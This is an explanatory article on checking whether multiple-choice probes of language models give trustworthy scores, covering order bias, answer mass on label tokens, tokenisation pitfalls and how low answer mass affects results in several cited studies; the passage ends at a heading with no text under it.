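# Order bias and answer mass as validity checks on multiple-choice probes of language models

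## What does a multiple-choice probe read from a language model?

A multiple-choice probe is a question with a fixed list of labelled options that a researcher gives to a language model to measure something about it, such as what it knows, what it prefers or how it judges a moral case. Before a language model writes anything, it computes a probability for every symbol that could come next. Researchers often look up the probabilities of the labels (A and B, say) and count the more probable label as the model's choice, instead of waiting for a written reply. Researchers also use "probe" for a small classifier trained on a model's internal activations, which multiple-choice probes don't involve.

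Two checks help show whether a multiple-choice probe's result can be trusted. The first tests for order bias, which occurs when the model's choice depends on the order of the options, regardless of their content. The second measures answer mass, the total probability that the model gives to the option labels rather than to anything else it could write next. A probe can fail either check and still return a number that looks normal.

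### From a prompt to a number

Language models read and write in tokens. Lin (2025), in *From Prompts to Constructs*, a review of psychological research on language models, defines a token as a word, subword or symbol unit. Each model has a fixed vocabulary of them. Calvin University's *Logits in Causal Language Models*, a programming exercise for students, works with a model whose vocabulary has 50,257 entries, so the model produces 50,257 scores for the token that follows the last word of the input. A function known as the softmax turns the scores into probabilities. If z(t) is the score of token t after the text c, then

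p(t | c) = exp(z(t)) / (the sum of exp(z) over the whole vocabulary)

so that every token gets a positive probability and all of them together sum to one. This list of probabilities is the next-token distribution. To produce text, a program draws one token from the distribution (or takes the most probable), adds it to the end of the input and runs the model again.

Lecture slides from Stanford University show how to get an answer from a language model's next-word distribution without generating any text. In their example, the model receives an unfinished statement about the sentiment of "I like Jackie Chan", and we compare the probability of "positive" as the next word with that of "negative".

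A multiple-choice probe compares the probabilities a language model gives to the letters that label the answers. *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (2024), a study of how models handle such questions, gives an example about the colour of corn. The prompt lists four options, from A for yellow to D for pink, and its last line ends in "The correct answer is:". The scored position is the place just after that colon, where the researcher reads the model's probability distribution over the next token. The four letters are the answer labels. The scoring rule picks the label with the highest probability and ignores the other fifty thousand or so tokens.

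In 2022, most researchers scored the text of each option separately instead of scoring option letters. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Multiple Choice Question Answering* (Robinson, Rytting and Wingate, 2022) points out that the probability of a phrase mixes how good it is as an answer with how common it is as English. A line from *Macbeth* may be the right answer to a question about Shakespeare and still be a very improbable string of words. Scoring letters avoids this problem, lets the model take in all the options at once, and needs only one run of the model instead of one or two per option. However, the model must then both find the answer and connect it to the right symbol. Robinson and colleagues call this second ability symbol binding, and they found that models differed greatly in it.

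Software usually reports log-probabilities instead of probabilities. Google's *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* explains that a log-probability is the natural logarithm of the probability. It is 0 for a token that is certain and more negative for less probable tokens. A probability of 0.7 has a log-probability of about −0.36, and 0.0006 has one of about −7.42. Google's interface lists at most the top 20 alternatives at each step, so a label that ranks lower may not appear in the output.

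### Where researchers use such probes

Benchmarks are the most familiar case. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks from leading machine-learning and language-processing conferences and found that 40.0% used multiple choice partially and 18.5% exclusively. Some of these score the model's written reply rather than its answer probabilities. A benchmark's answer key can expose a model that picks letters without regard to content, because the model's accuracy falls to chance if the key spreads the correct answers evenly over the letters.

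Questions about opinions, preferences and values have no answer key. Researchers give a model survey questions written for people and compare its answers with those of a human population. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, asked ten frontier models about twenty moral dilemmas in many logically equivalent forms. *Validity Without Ground Truth* (2026) borrows from the branch of economics that asks people what they would pay for things, and has models vote on proposals at different tax levels. If the order of the options biased models toward "yes", it would raise the yes vote at every tax level. The paper concedes that such a bias could explain why some models vote yes at nearly any tax level. A reader would then mistake an effect of option order for indifference to cost.

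Models also grade the output of other models, and much of the software for this reads labels. In *Scoring the Wrong Question*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined the settings files of some widely available evaluation packages. In AlpacaEval, 12 of 44 judge configurations read log-probabilities over a fixed set of answers. In OpenCompass, 27 of 131 quote a lettered question to the judge and take the first A or B in its reply as the verdict.

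Researchers also use probes to compare a model before and after an intervention. They fine-tune the model (train it further on chosen examples) or steer it (add a vector to its internal activations while it runs), repeat the probe, and interpret the shift in the label probabilities as the intervention's effect. A fault in the probe can then be mistaken for a finding about the intervention.

### A share of almost nothing

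Take an invented two-option question, with the following distribution at the scored position.

| Next token | Probability | Log-probability | After renormalising |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The" | 0.7 | −0.36 | left out |
| A | 0.0006 | −7.42 | 0.75 |
| B | 0.0002 | −8.52 | 0.25 |
| all others together | 0.2992 | | left out |

The researcher turns these two small probabilities into a preference by renormalising them, which means dividing each label's probability by the sum over the labels so that they add up to one. For A, this gives 0.0006 / (0.0006 + 0.0002) = 0.75. The researcher then reports in the results table that the model chooses A with 75% probability.

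The answer mass, though, is 0.0008, so fewer than one reply in a thousand would open with either letter. The most probable token in the whole vocabulary (the unrestricted argmax) is "The", so the model is most likely about to start a sentence. That sentence might name A, name B, or object to the question, and the 75% contains no information about which.

The 75% score doesn't show how much probability the model puts on the labels, because dividing by their total cancels it out. A model with 0.0006 on A and 0.0002 on B gets the same score as one with 0.6 on A and 0.2 on B, which puts four fifths of its probability on the labels. The gap between the two log-probabilities is also the same, 1.10 in both cases. If fine-tuning swapped the first model's two probabilities, the reported preference would go from 75% for A to 75% for B. That would look like a large change in a before-and-after table,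 but each label's probability would have changed by only 0.0004.

Real distributions can be much more extreme than this. Guo and colleagues gave models a prompt that quoted a reading-comprehension question, including its instruction to answer A, B, C or D, and then asked them to forecast whether 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 out of 100 readers would answer correctly. On one such item, Qwen3-4B, a small open model from Alibaba, gave the letter A a probability that rounds to 1.0. The five permitted numbers had a combined probability of about 5 × 10⁻¹². When the researchers let the model write freely, it answered the quoted question first, with "A", and then gave its forecast, "50", on the next line. The scorer was reading the forecast from the position where the model was answering the quoted question, and renormalising over the five numbers would still have returned a forecast.

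When the answer mass is low, the renormalised score describes a choice the model was unlikely to make, so there must be a separate reason to believe the score. Such a score can still be informative, since Guo and colleagues also found low-mass scores that ranked a model's right answers above its wrong ones quite well.

### The same letter twice

A second invented question is which city the model would rather visit. With Lisbon as option A and Oslo as option B, the model assigns a probability of 0.62 to A and 0.31 to B. The answer mass is high, at 0.93, and the renormalised preference for Lisbon is 67%.

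The researcher then swaps the options and asks again, and the two prompts form a swapped pair. With Oslo as A and Lisbon as B, the model assigns a probability of 0.58 to A and 0.35 to B. The mass is again 0.93, but the preference is now 62% for Oslo.

The model chose A in both orders, so its choice followed either the label or the position in the list. A researcher would therefore report a preference for Lisbon or Oslo depending on which city they listed first, with high answer mass either way. Because A is both the first letter and the first line, one swap cannot separate a label effect (a pull toward the symbol) from a position effect (a pull toward the place). That takes further arrangements of the same question. The model may still prefer one of the cities, but if so, the layout is strong enough to override that preference.

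Robinson and colleagues reported a case just like this from GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model. With the options in the order pizza, lollipop, French beans, the most probable label was A, for pizza. When the list was reversed, it was still A, which now stood for French beans. Huang's 2026 results suggest that newer models still have this kind of problem. In all 23 configurations of the ten frontier models, the form of the question biased the answer in at least one way, and the sources of bias included position and label.

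Passing one check is no evidence of passing the other. The invented city question has plenty of answer mass, but the model's choice reverses when the options are swapped. The earlier invented question has almost no answer mass, and its order bias is unknown because the researcher asked it in only one order.

### The probe as an instrument

It is useful to treat everything between the model and the score as a measuring instrument. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that evaluating AI systems poses the same kind of problem social scientists have long faced in measuring things nobody can observe directly, such as ideology or democracy. They distinguish the broad concept, the researcher's explicit definition of it, the instrument that puts that definition into practice, and the resulting measurements. The instrument consists of the procedures and materials that produce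 the numbers, including scoring rules. For a multiple-choice probe, it includes the prompt, the order of the options, the labels, the scored position and the scoring rule. Changing any of these changes the instrument, even if the question reads the same to a human.

Order bias and answer mass check whether a probe works as an instrument, but they don't test whether the definition behind it is a good one. *Rethinking LLM Bias Probing Using Lessons from the Social Sciences* (Morehouse, Swaroop and Pan, 2025) describes two studies of gender bias about occupations. In one, models consistently paired male names with male-dominated professions, while in the other, a model gave equivalent scores to men's and women's résumés of comparable quality. Both instruments may have worked well. Swapping the order of the options wouldn't reconcile the results, because associating names with jobs and scoring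 résumés are different things to measure.

Social scientists expect a measuring instrument to be reliable and valid. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) borrows a short definition of each: reliability is "can it be repeated?" and validity is "is it right?" The simplest kind of reliability, test-retest reliability, means that measurements taken at different times agree as long as what they measure has not changed. The paper's example of a measure that lacks it is a statistical model for rating teachers, which gave one experienced New York teacher 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next.

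Probes of language models tend to give almost the same answers when repeated. Lin observes that test-retest consistency is near perfect at temperature 0, the setting at which a model always writes its most probable token. Reading the probabilities directly also removes the randomness of sampling. Going by the list in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025), the remaining variation comes from small floating-point differences and occasional unannounced updates to the model. So a researcher who gets the same answer from a hundred runs has shown only that the computation is repeatable.

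Suppose a probe of caution has 200 questions, each with a cautious option and a reckless one, and the model answers A every time. The probe is perfectly reliable, since a second run gives the same 200 answers, but it is invalid because the score depends only on the order of the options. The model scores 100% cautious if the researcher always lists the cautious option first, and 0% if the reckless option always comes first. If the order is random, it scores near 50% and looks like a model with no settled leaning either way.

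Lin compares this to a clinical thermometer in boiling water, which shows its maximum every time. That reading reflects the limits of the thermometer and very little about the water. High reliability therefore does not guarantee validity, but low reliability limits it, because the correlation between a measure and whatever it should predict cannot exceed the square root of the measure's reliability. With a reliability of 0.40, for example, the correlation can be at most about 0.63.

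The always-A probe fails a stricter reliability check, in which psychologists compare equivalent versions of a test, called parallel forms. The same question with its options exchanged is about as equivalent as two versions can get, yet when answers are scored by option rather than by letter, the always-A probe picks a different option in each version of every swapped pair. Whether this is a failure of reliability or validity is partly a matter of taste. *A validity-guided workflow* concludes from a similar case that if changing the labels from "(A), (B)" to "1., 2." substantially changes the results, the instrument is measuring features of the prompt.

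Many benchmark papers lack checks of this sort. Of those that Bean and colleagues reviewed, 53.4% offered some evidence that the benchmark measured what it claimed to, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results. Bean and colleagues recommend including test items that permute the input, as a swapped pair does, and testing separately whether a model can follow the required answer format. Answer mass gives evidence about whether the model can follow the format, and a researcher who already has the next-token distribution can compute it without running the model again.

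## How is the probability on the answer labels measured?

Most of the difficulty in measuring answer mass is in knowing which entries of the next-token distribution to add up. A label such as A can correspond to several tokens, and which one the model is likely to write depends on how the prompt ends.

### The procedure

Guo and colleagues describe a procedure that works for any model whose full next-token distribution is available. It starts from the exact text the model receives, denoted c. Developers train chat models on conversations in which special markers open and close each turn, and a short piece of code called the chat template wraps the researcher's question in those markers. The text c ends with the marker that opens the model's turn, followed by the answer stem if there is one. The scored position is the one immediately after c.

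The researcher then encodes each label as a continuation of c, because a tokeniser, the program that cuts text into tokens, may turn the same letter into one token at the start of a line and a different token after a colon. The researcher tokenises c, then c with the label attached, and takes the tokens that the second list adds to the first. This works only if the second list begins with the whole of the first. Sometimes the tokeniser merges the end of the prompt with the start of the label, which leaves no boundary at which to read the label's probability. The code of Guo and colleagues records a missing value in that case, since a zero would look like a real measurement.

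The researcher then checks that the labels' first tokens differ from one another, runs the model, applies the softmax to the whole vocabulary, and adds up the probabilities of those first tokens, counting each token once. If O is the set of labels and t₁(o | c) is the first token of label o after the text c, the answer mass is

μ(c) = the sum of p(t | c) over the distinct tokens t in { t₁(o | c) : o in O }

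The last step is to record the unrestricted argmax, the most probable token in the whole vocabulary. It usually agrees with the mass. Guo and colleagues found that the two checks disagreed on 13 of 1,024 readings from eight models. In most of these, an option was the most probable token, but all the options together held less than half of the probability. The argmax is still worth storing because it shows what the model is about to write instead of a label. When the mass is low, the right fix depends on whether that token is, for example, "The" or a bare space.

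### When the mass is only an upper bound

If every label is a single token, μ(c) is the probability that the reply opens with one of those tokens. Even then, μ(c) can overstate how often the model answers. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, sometimes begins a reply with prose such as "A clever question!", and summing over the label tokens counts that opening as the answer A.

The bound is looser for labels longer than one token. Qwen3 models split "10" into two tokens, and the probability of the first, "1", also includes replies of 15 or 100. The probabilities of the full options sum to at most μ(c) if no option's token sequence is the beginning of another's. The options are then mutually exclusive replies, so the probabilities of those that share a first token cannot sum to more than the probability of that token. The argument fails if both "1" and "12" are options. If "1" has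 a probability of 0.30 and a "2" follows it half the time, "12" has a probability of 0.15. The two probabilities sum to 0.45, although only 30% of replies begin with "1".

The alternative is to score whole labels. In *The Unsampled Truth*, Schwager, Hau and colleagues (2026) gave personality questionnaires to 13 open models using five sets of answer symbols, including Roman numerals and x1 to x5. When a label had several tokens, they multiplied the successive token probabilities. If one label can begin another, the product also needs the probability that the label ends there. In *Language-Model Ratings of Depression Reflect the Rater More Than the Patient*, Baihan Lin (2026) had models read interviews and give a total depression score from 0 to 24. The intended rule multiplies each number's probability by the probability that the next token is not a digit, so that a reply of "12" is not counted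 as "1". The code applied this factor only to numbers that begin a longer candidate. Rescoring 25 participants with four models showed that this error changed totals by at most 0.008 points.

### Spaces and separators

Most tokenisers have one token for "A" and another for "A" with a space in front. The model normally writes the first after a line break and the second after a colon. A researcher who measures the probability of the wrong token will find almost no answer mass, even if the model is answering well.

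Guo and colleagues measured both versions on the judging prompt of AlpacaEval, one of the evaluation packages they examined. These are the median masses for four of their seven models.

| Model | Rendered prompt ends in whitespace | Labels alone | Labels with a leading space |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | yes | 1.000 | 2.9 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | yes | 0.430 | 6.4 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Mistral-7B | no | 9.2 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.994 |
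| Falcon-7B | no | 7.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.025 |

Qwen3-4B and Mistral-7B both put nearly all their probability on a verdict, but on opposite versions of it. The chat templates of Mistral and Falcon leave out the final separator, the space or line break between the last marker and the reply, so the model has to write it. On the forecasting prompt described earlier, Mistral's most common top token was a bare space (30 of 64 items), and Falcon's top token was a space or a line break on all 64. When the researchers added one space to the end of the prompt, the top token was a digit on 63 of 64 items for Mistral and the start of a permitted number on 63 of 64 for Falcon. A missing separator can be spotted in the last few characters of the rendered prompt. Whitespace at the end does not guarantee a high mass, though, as SmolLM2's 0.430 shows.

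Accuracy may barely change when a probe reads the wrong label tokens. Qwen3-4B answered 240 reading-comprehension questions, half of them with notes that contained the answer. On that half, the median mass on the answer letters was about 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ when they were read with a leading space and 1.000 when they were read without one. Yet the two readings picked the same option on 96.25% of all 240 questions, and accuracy was 69.6% with the space and 72.1% without it.

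Tokenising the labels separately from the prompt causes a related error. Some tokenisers put a word-boundary marker in front of any string that stands alone, so A, B, C and D all appear to begin with that marker. For Mistral on the forecasting prompt, this method gave a mass of 0.4545, which was the probability of a bare space. The correct value was 3.9 × 10⁻⁶. For Phi-3, a small Microsoft model, with an answer stem, it gave 1.3 × 10⁻⁸ when the correct value was 0.933. The error therefore hid Mistral's failure to put probability on the labels and made Phi-3 appear to fail when it had not. Skipping the marker and scoring the next token doesn't fix this, because the result then assumes that the model has already written the marker. Doing so gave 0.9935 for Mistral and 0.039 for Phi-3, which are both badly wrong.

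### Labels that begin with the same token

A high mass is uninformative if the labels share a first token. G-Eval, a method in which a model rates summaries on a scale from 1 to 5, uses a prompt that ends in "Coherence:" with no space after it. On Qwen3-4B, the five digits had a mass of 1.3 × 10⁻⁵. When Guo and colleagues put a space in front of each digit, the mass rose to 0.994, but only because this tokeniser splits a space and a digit into two tokens. All five options began with the same space, and 0.994 was the probability of writing that space. First-token scores were constant on all seven models, so their correlation with human ratings was undefined.

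Whether labels share a first token depends on the model's vocabulary as well as on the label strings. GPT-2 gives the five spaced digits different first tokens. Guo and colleagues checked the tokenisers of eleven models, and all of them gave " (A)" and " (B)" the same first token, but none did so for " yes" and " no". Researchers have to repeat the check whenever the end of the prompt changes, because adding an answer stem can make labels share a first token or stop them from sharing one. On Phi-3, the forecast options shared a first token until the researchers added the stem.

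Shared tokens also cause double counting when a program loops over the options and adds each one's first-token probability, because it adds a shared token's probability once for every option that begins with it. On 16 items, Guo and colleagues got a median of 4.985 from such a sum, five times the correct value of 0.997. The error is obvious here because no probability can exceed 1, but a true mass of 0.15 would have come out as 0.75, and the error would have gone unnoticed.

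### How much the space before the letter changes accuracy

*Mind the Gap* (Sanz-Guerrero, Bui and von der Wense, 2025) studies the most common case, a prompt whose last line is "Answer:". In published work, some researchers add a space after the colon and measure the probability of the letter alone, while others end the prompt at the colon and measure the probability of the letter with a space before it. These are different tokens in Llama 3.1, where D is token 35 without the space and token 423 with it.

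The team ran 15 open models both ways on MMLU, a benchmark of questions from 57 fields. Every model was more accurate when the space was joined to the letter, by between 0.1 and 2.5 percentage points, and the difference was statistically significant for all but two models. These small differences changed which model came first. Llama 3.1 70B Instruct led when the space was separate (82.3% against 81.9%), but Qwen 2.5 72B led when it was joined (83.2% against 82.6%). The largest effect was on HellaSwag, a test of choosing a sensible continuation, where Qwen 2.5 72B gained more than 11 points.

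They also measured calibration error, the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy across groups of answers with similar confidence. It fell for most of the 15 models, including from 7.4 to 1.7 for Gemma 3 4B, but rose slightly for three. For Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy still rose when the prompt included five worked examples (63.9% to 65.8%). When the model reasoned step by step before answering, the gain shrank to half a percentage point and was no longer significant. Numeric labels were unaffected because this tokeniser always splits the space from the digit, which makes the two readings the same.

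A plausible explanation is that tokenisers normally attach a space to the word after it, so a prompt ending in a lone space is an unusual thing for the model to continue. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues recommend always reading the space and letter as one token. This is good advice for prompts that end in a colon, but it would fail badly with a chat template that ends in a line break, as the AlpacaEval figures for Qwen3-4B show. Their accuracies come from probabilities renormalised over the letters, so they don't show how much mass the letters received with or without the space. It is safer to measure both for each model and template.

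### Adding up the variants of a label

A researcher can also count each option both with and without a leading space. In the depression study, Lin began each reply with "Answer:" and added the probabilities of the two versions of each option. Lin then used the sum over all options, before renormalising, to measure how well the model kept to the format. The median sum ranged from 0.89 for Llama 3.2 1B to 1.00 for several of the other ten models.

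Including label variants adds each variant's first token to the set in the formula, with each distinct token still counted once. Each label's share must come only from tokens that no other label uses. If the spaced variants all begin with a bare-space token, that token can't be assigned to any one label, so the researcher should score the full sequences instead.

Summing the probabilities of an option's variants can change which option wins. In Lin's example, one option has two variants with a probability of 0.25 each, and another has a single variant at 0.40. The first option wins on summed probability, with 0.50, but a program that always writes the most probable token would write the second. Neither method is wrong, but one compares totals and the other compares single tokens, so the scoring rule has to specify which to use.

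Any list of variants is also incomplete. Models may write a lower-case letter, or an opening bracket and the letter as one token, and whatever the list omits counts as missing mass, which can distort comparisons between papers. Schwager and colleagues report the probability outside the answer labels, which they call off-option mass. It was 10% to 15% for most of their models, over 30% for the two larger Ministral-3 models, and under 2.2% for Qwen3-8B and 14B. Part of a figure like 30% could be answers in a form that the researcher didn't list. Checking the most probable tokens outside the list usually shows whether this is the case.

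### When the interface hides the probabilities

Everything so far assumes access to the whole distribution. *Mind the Gap* leaves out commercial models because their interfaces don't provide it. Where an interface returns only the 20 most probable tokens, the mass can be bounded but not known exactly. Let S be the total for the labels on the list, k the number of label tokens missing from it, q the probability of the last token on the list, and r the probability left over after all 20. No missing token can be more probable than q, so

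S ≤ μ(c) ≤ S + the smaller of r and k × q

For example, a question might have four labels, with A at 0.50, B at 0.30, and C and D missing from the list of the top 20 tokens. If the twentieth token has a probability of 0.001, C and D can have at most 0.001 each, so the total mass on the labels is between 0.800 and 0.802, a range narrow enough to treat as exact. The list also limits the mass when it contains none of the labels. If a question has two labels and neither is in the top 20, then 20 other tokens are at least as probable as each of them, so the two labels together can have at most 2/22 of the probability, or about 9%. In that case the researcher can't tell which label the model prefers, because the ratio of the two probabilities could be anything.

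Many pipelines instead assign probabilities to the missing options. Jian, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation*, had models answer survey questions as members of 2,420 demographic groups and read the top 20 tokens each time. Their rule divides the leftover probability r equally among the missing options, caps each share at the probability of the least probable option on the list, and then renormalises. In the example above, if the 20 tokens total 0.96, then C and D get 0.02 each, at least twenty times their true probabilities. The distortion is small here because A and B hold so much of the probability.

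The serious problem is that the pipeline assigns the same probability to every option when no valid option appears. A model that was about to write something else is then recorded as evenly split among the answers, and it can't be distinguished from a model that is undecided. Storing a missing value instead, and counting the missing values, keeps the two cases separate.

### Counting valid answers in sampled text

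Some interfaces return only text. The counterpart of answer mass is then the valid-answer rate, the share of sampled replies that contain a valid answer. Being a count from a sample, it needs a confidence interval. For a share p from n independent replies, the Wilson interval, a standard choice that behaves well near 0 and 1, runs between

( p + z²/2n ± z × √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ) / ( 1 + z²/n )

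with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence. If 93 of 100 replies are valid, the interval is 86% to 97%. If all 100 are valid, it is 96% to 100%, and if none are, it is 0% to 4%. A hundred replies therefore can't distinguish a mass of 0.02 from one of 10⁻¹⁵, though either is bad news for a score read from the first token. The interval also assumes independent replies to one question. For replies pooled from several questions it will usually be too narrow, and resampling whole questions gives a more honest range.

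Valid answers can be counted strictly or leniently, and the two rates can differ greatly. A strict count accepts only replies that open with a label. At temperature 1, where the program samples from the model's unaltered probabilities, the strict rate estimates the answer mass. A lenient count accepts a label anywhere in the reply, as in "I would choose B". On the forecasting prompt, the median mass of the permitted numbers was below 10⁻⁷ on each of three Qwen3 models. But the same models answered the quoted question first and then wrote a permitted number within the first 16 tokens of the reply on 61 to 63 of the 64 items. The lenient rate was therefore above 95%, while the strict rate would have been zero.

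The two methods can also agree closely. Jian and colleagues compared first-token distributions with 100 sampled replies per prompt on four open models and found a mean similarity of 0.980, where 1 means identical. Their prompts made close agreement much more likely, because they asked for a single letter and included three worked examples of the format.

### Models that reason before they answer

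Many current models write out their reasoning before they reply, so the first token of their turn is a marker that opens the reasoning. Guo and colleagues ran lm-polygraph, a library that estimates a model's confidence in its own answers, on Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B with reasoning left on. On all 64 items, the opening marker was the most probable token at the position where the library checked for the word "True".

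The researcher should score the labels at the position where the final answer begins. One way to reach that position is to skip or limit the reasoning. Lin left the reasoning block empty for a reasoning model from DeepSeek, and for OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b set the reasoning effort to low and read the answer in the channel reserved for final replies. This needs only one run, but an empty block measures the model without the reasoning it would normally do. The other way is to let the model reason, wait for the marker that closes the reasoning, add the answer stem and read the label probabilities there. Those probabilities depend on the particular chain of reasoning, so the researcher should sample several chains and average over them. A chain that hits the length limit before it closes has produced no answer and should count as a failure.

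### Why one summary number is not enough

Each question in a probe has its own answer mass. Guo and colleagues report the median, the minimum and the number of questions below a floor they set at 0.5. These are some of their results for the forecasting prompt with an answer stem.

| Model | Median mass | Minimum | Items below 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 0.99999 | 0.99966 | 0 of 64 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.99940 | 0.17702 | 2 of 64 |
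| Mistral-7B | 0.99050 | 0.00216 | 7 of 64 |
| Falcon-7B | 0.53214 | 0.33557 | 5 of 64 |

Mistral has more items below the floor than Falcon, and on its worst item the options hold about 0.2% of the probability. Yet its median is almost as high as Qwen3-14B's and far higher than Falcon's. A median can stay high even when nearly half the items fail. The minimum shows whether any item failed, but not how many did. Qwen3-4B's minimum is 0.177, though 62 of its 64 items are above the floor. The count of items below the floor shows how many failed, but it treats an item at 0.49 the same as one at 10⁻¹⁵.

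The mean is a poor substitute for any of them. If half the items had an answer mass of 1.0 and half had 10⁻¹², the mean would be 0.5, which is far from the value for any item.

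## What does low or high answer mass show?

Experiments have found that when the answer mass is low, the renormalised score can be worthless or still quite good. The clearest example of a worthless score comes from the forecasting experiment by Guo and colleagues.

### A forecast read too early

In the experiment, the same model played three roles in turn. As the writer, it compressed a passage from a school English exam into a note of at most 32 words. As the reader, it saw only the note and answered a multiple-choice question about the passage. As the forecaster, it received the forecasting prompt described earlier, which contained the note and the whole question, and estimated how many of 100 such readers would be right. The researchers renormalised the probabilities of the five permitted numbers (10, 30, 50, 70 and 90) and used the weighted mean of those numbers as the predicted chance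 that the reader would be right. For example, a model with 25% on "50" and 75% on "90" forecasts 80%.

To compare models, they ran the forecasting step alone on 64 questions with one fixed note. The answer labels here are the five numbers.

| Model | Median answer mass | Items with a letter A–D as the top token | The same, with the letter instruction deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 63 of 64 | 0 |
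| Qwen3-8B | 8.1 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 61 | 0 |
| Qwen3-14B | 1.4 × 10⁻⁸ | 62 | 0 |
| Phi-3 | 5.8 × 10⁻⁴ | 63 | 32 |
| Mistral-7B | 3.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 30 | 1 |
| Falcon-7B | 1.05 × 10⁻⁴ | 0 | 0 or 1 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 0.39 | 46 | 1 |

Two further models, Qwen3-32B and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, also had medians below 0.01.

For the last column, the researchers deleted only the sentence "Answer with exactly one of: A, B, C, D." from the quoted question. In the three smaller Qwen3 models, letters no longer topped the distribution, and the median mass on the numbers rose to nearly 1. When the researchers deleted the list of options instead, a letter was still the top token on 67% to 89% of items for those models. So the quoted instruction made these models start with a letter. Phi-3 still started with a letter unless both the instruction and the options were deleted. Mistral and Falcon still had almost no mass on the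 numbers after the instruction was deleted, because of the missing separator described earlier.

Alternatively, the models may have been copying an answer from the note. The researchers tested this on Qwen3-4B with 60 notes about unrelated passages, which contained no answer to copy, and a letter was still the top token on 58 of them. They also replaced the sentence with other instructions. With an instruction for readers to translate the passage into French, six of the seven models did some translating themselves, on 22% to 97% of items, according to a judge model.

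### What the low mass did to the forecasts

The researchers then tested whether the forecasts predicted anything, using 240 passages and each model's own notes. Their main measure was AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. If each passage that the reader got right is paired with each one that it got wrong, the AUC is the share of pairs in which the passage it got right has the higher forecast, with ties counting as half. For example, if the reader was right on passages with forecasts of 0.7, 0.6 and 0.4 and wrong on passages with 0.5 and 0.3, five of the six pairs are in the correct order and the AUC is 0.83, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

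For the three Qwen3 models, the renormalised forecast was no better than guessing, with an average AUC of 0.4929 (95% interval 0.439 to 0.546). The researchers then added an answer stem, "Out of 100 such readers, about", and scored the same five numbers after it. The average AUC rose by 0.122 (interval 0.045 to 0.199) to 0.6152. For Llama-3-8B, the AUC rose from 0.523 to 0.604. The models, options and renormalisation stayed the same, so the gains came from adding the stem and reading the numbers after it.

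An AUC of 0.6152 is still a weak ranking, and AUC doesn't measure whether the probabilities are the right size. For that, Guo and colleagues used the Brier score, the mean squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the reader was right, 0 if not), where lower is better. The stem cut it from 0.4749 to 0.2544, which is still worse than the 0.2500 from forecasting 50% for every passage, or the 0.2150 from a constant forecast set to each model's actual success rate. The original scores were high because the most probable of the five numbers was usually 10 (on 187 to 236 of the 240 passages, depending on the model), while the readers were right about 70% of the time. The stem removed that error and gave some ability to rank passages.

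### Low mass with a good ranking

The same paper contains a counterexample. The lm-polygraph library computes its confidence measure, P(True), by showing the model a question and its own answer, asking whether that answer is (A) True or (B) False, and reading the probability that the reply starts with "True". Guo and colleagues turned off the Qwen3 models' reasoning and ran this on 500 questions from MMLU and 500 from TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions with short written answers.

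The models almost never began their responses with "True". On TriviaQA they usually began with one of the labels, "(A" or "(B". On MMLU, where the quoted question has its own lettered options, they usually began with a letter answering that question. The table gives the AUC for ranking the models' right answers above their wrong ones, averaged over three Qwen3 models.

| What the researchers scored | Median answer mass | AUC on MMLU | AUC on TriviaQA |
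|---|---|---|---|
| The probability of "True" | at most 5.1 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.503 | 0.473 |
| "True" renormalised against "False" | at most 5.1 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.660 | 0.860 |
| "A" renormalised against "B" after an answer stem | close to 1 | 0.632 | 0.868 |

When the answer options received less than a ten-millionth of the probability, renormalising over them ranked the answers about as well as scoring the labels after a stem. The differences between the last two rows were within statistical uncertainty on both benchmarks.

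The raw probability of "True" failed because it is the total mass on "True" and "False" multiplied by the share of that mass on "True". For Qwen3-4B on MMLU, the share alone had an AUC of 0.674. The mass tended to be lower when the model's answer was right (AUC 0.353), so their product had an AUC of only 0.423. Renormalising helped in this case because it removed the mass from the score.

A plausible reason the ratio was informative here but not in the forecasting task is that on TriviaQA the model was already giving the verdict the researchers wanted, only in another form. It was about to write "(A", which stands for "True", and renormalising "(A" against "(B" at that position gave an AUC of 0.857. In the forecasting task, the model was answering a different question. This can't be the whole explanation, because on MMLU the models were also mostly answering a different question, and the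 ratio of "True" to "False" still gave an AUC of 0.660.

Ordinary benchmark questions show the same mixture. In *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling*, Cappelletti, Poppi and colleagues (2025) counted how often the most probable token in the full vocabulary was a valid label, and separately measured accuracy when they compared only the labels. These are their results on SciQ, a set of four-option science questions.

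| Model | Valid top token | Accuracy from labels | Valid top token, with stem | Accuracy from labels, with stem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2-7B | 95.7% | 97.5% | 99.9% | 97.4% |
| Phi-4-14B | 11.7% | 95.4% | 86.7% | 98.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.4% | 97.1% | 100.0% | 98.3% |
| Gemma-7B | 0.0% | 89.0% | 95.0% | 95.1% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.0% | 31.8% | 99.8% | 98.3% |

Llama-3.1-8B's top token was a label on only one question in forty, yet its most probable label was correct 97% of the time. The two Gemma models always began with "The", so their top token was never a label. One still scored 89.0%, but the other scored 31.8%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. The second model could answer the questions, since it scored 98.3% with a stem.

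Only the answer key distinguishes the two Gemma models in this table. Questions about preferences have no key, so a researcher who saw the same 0% answer mass for both models couldn't tell which model's scores to believe. Low mass is therefore a good reason to distrust a score, but it doesn't prove the score wrong.

### The idea that missing mass hides the answer

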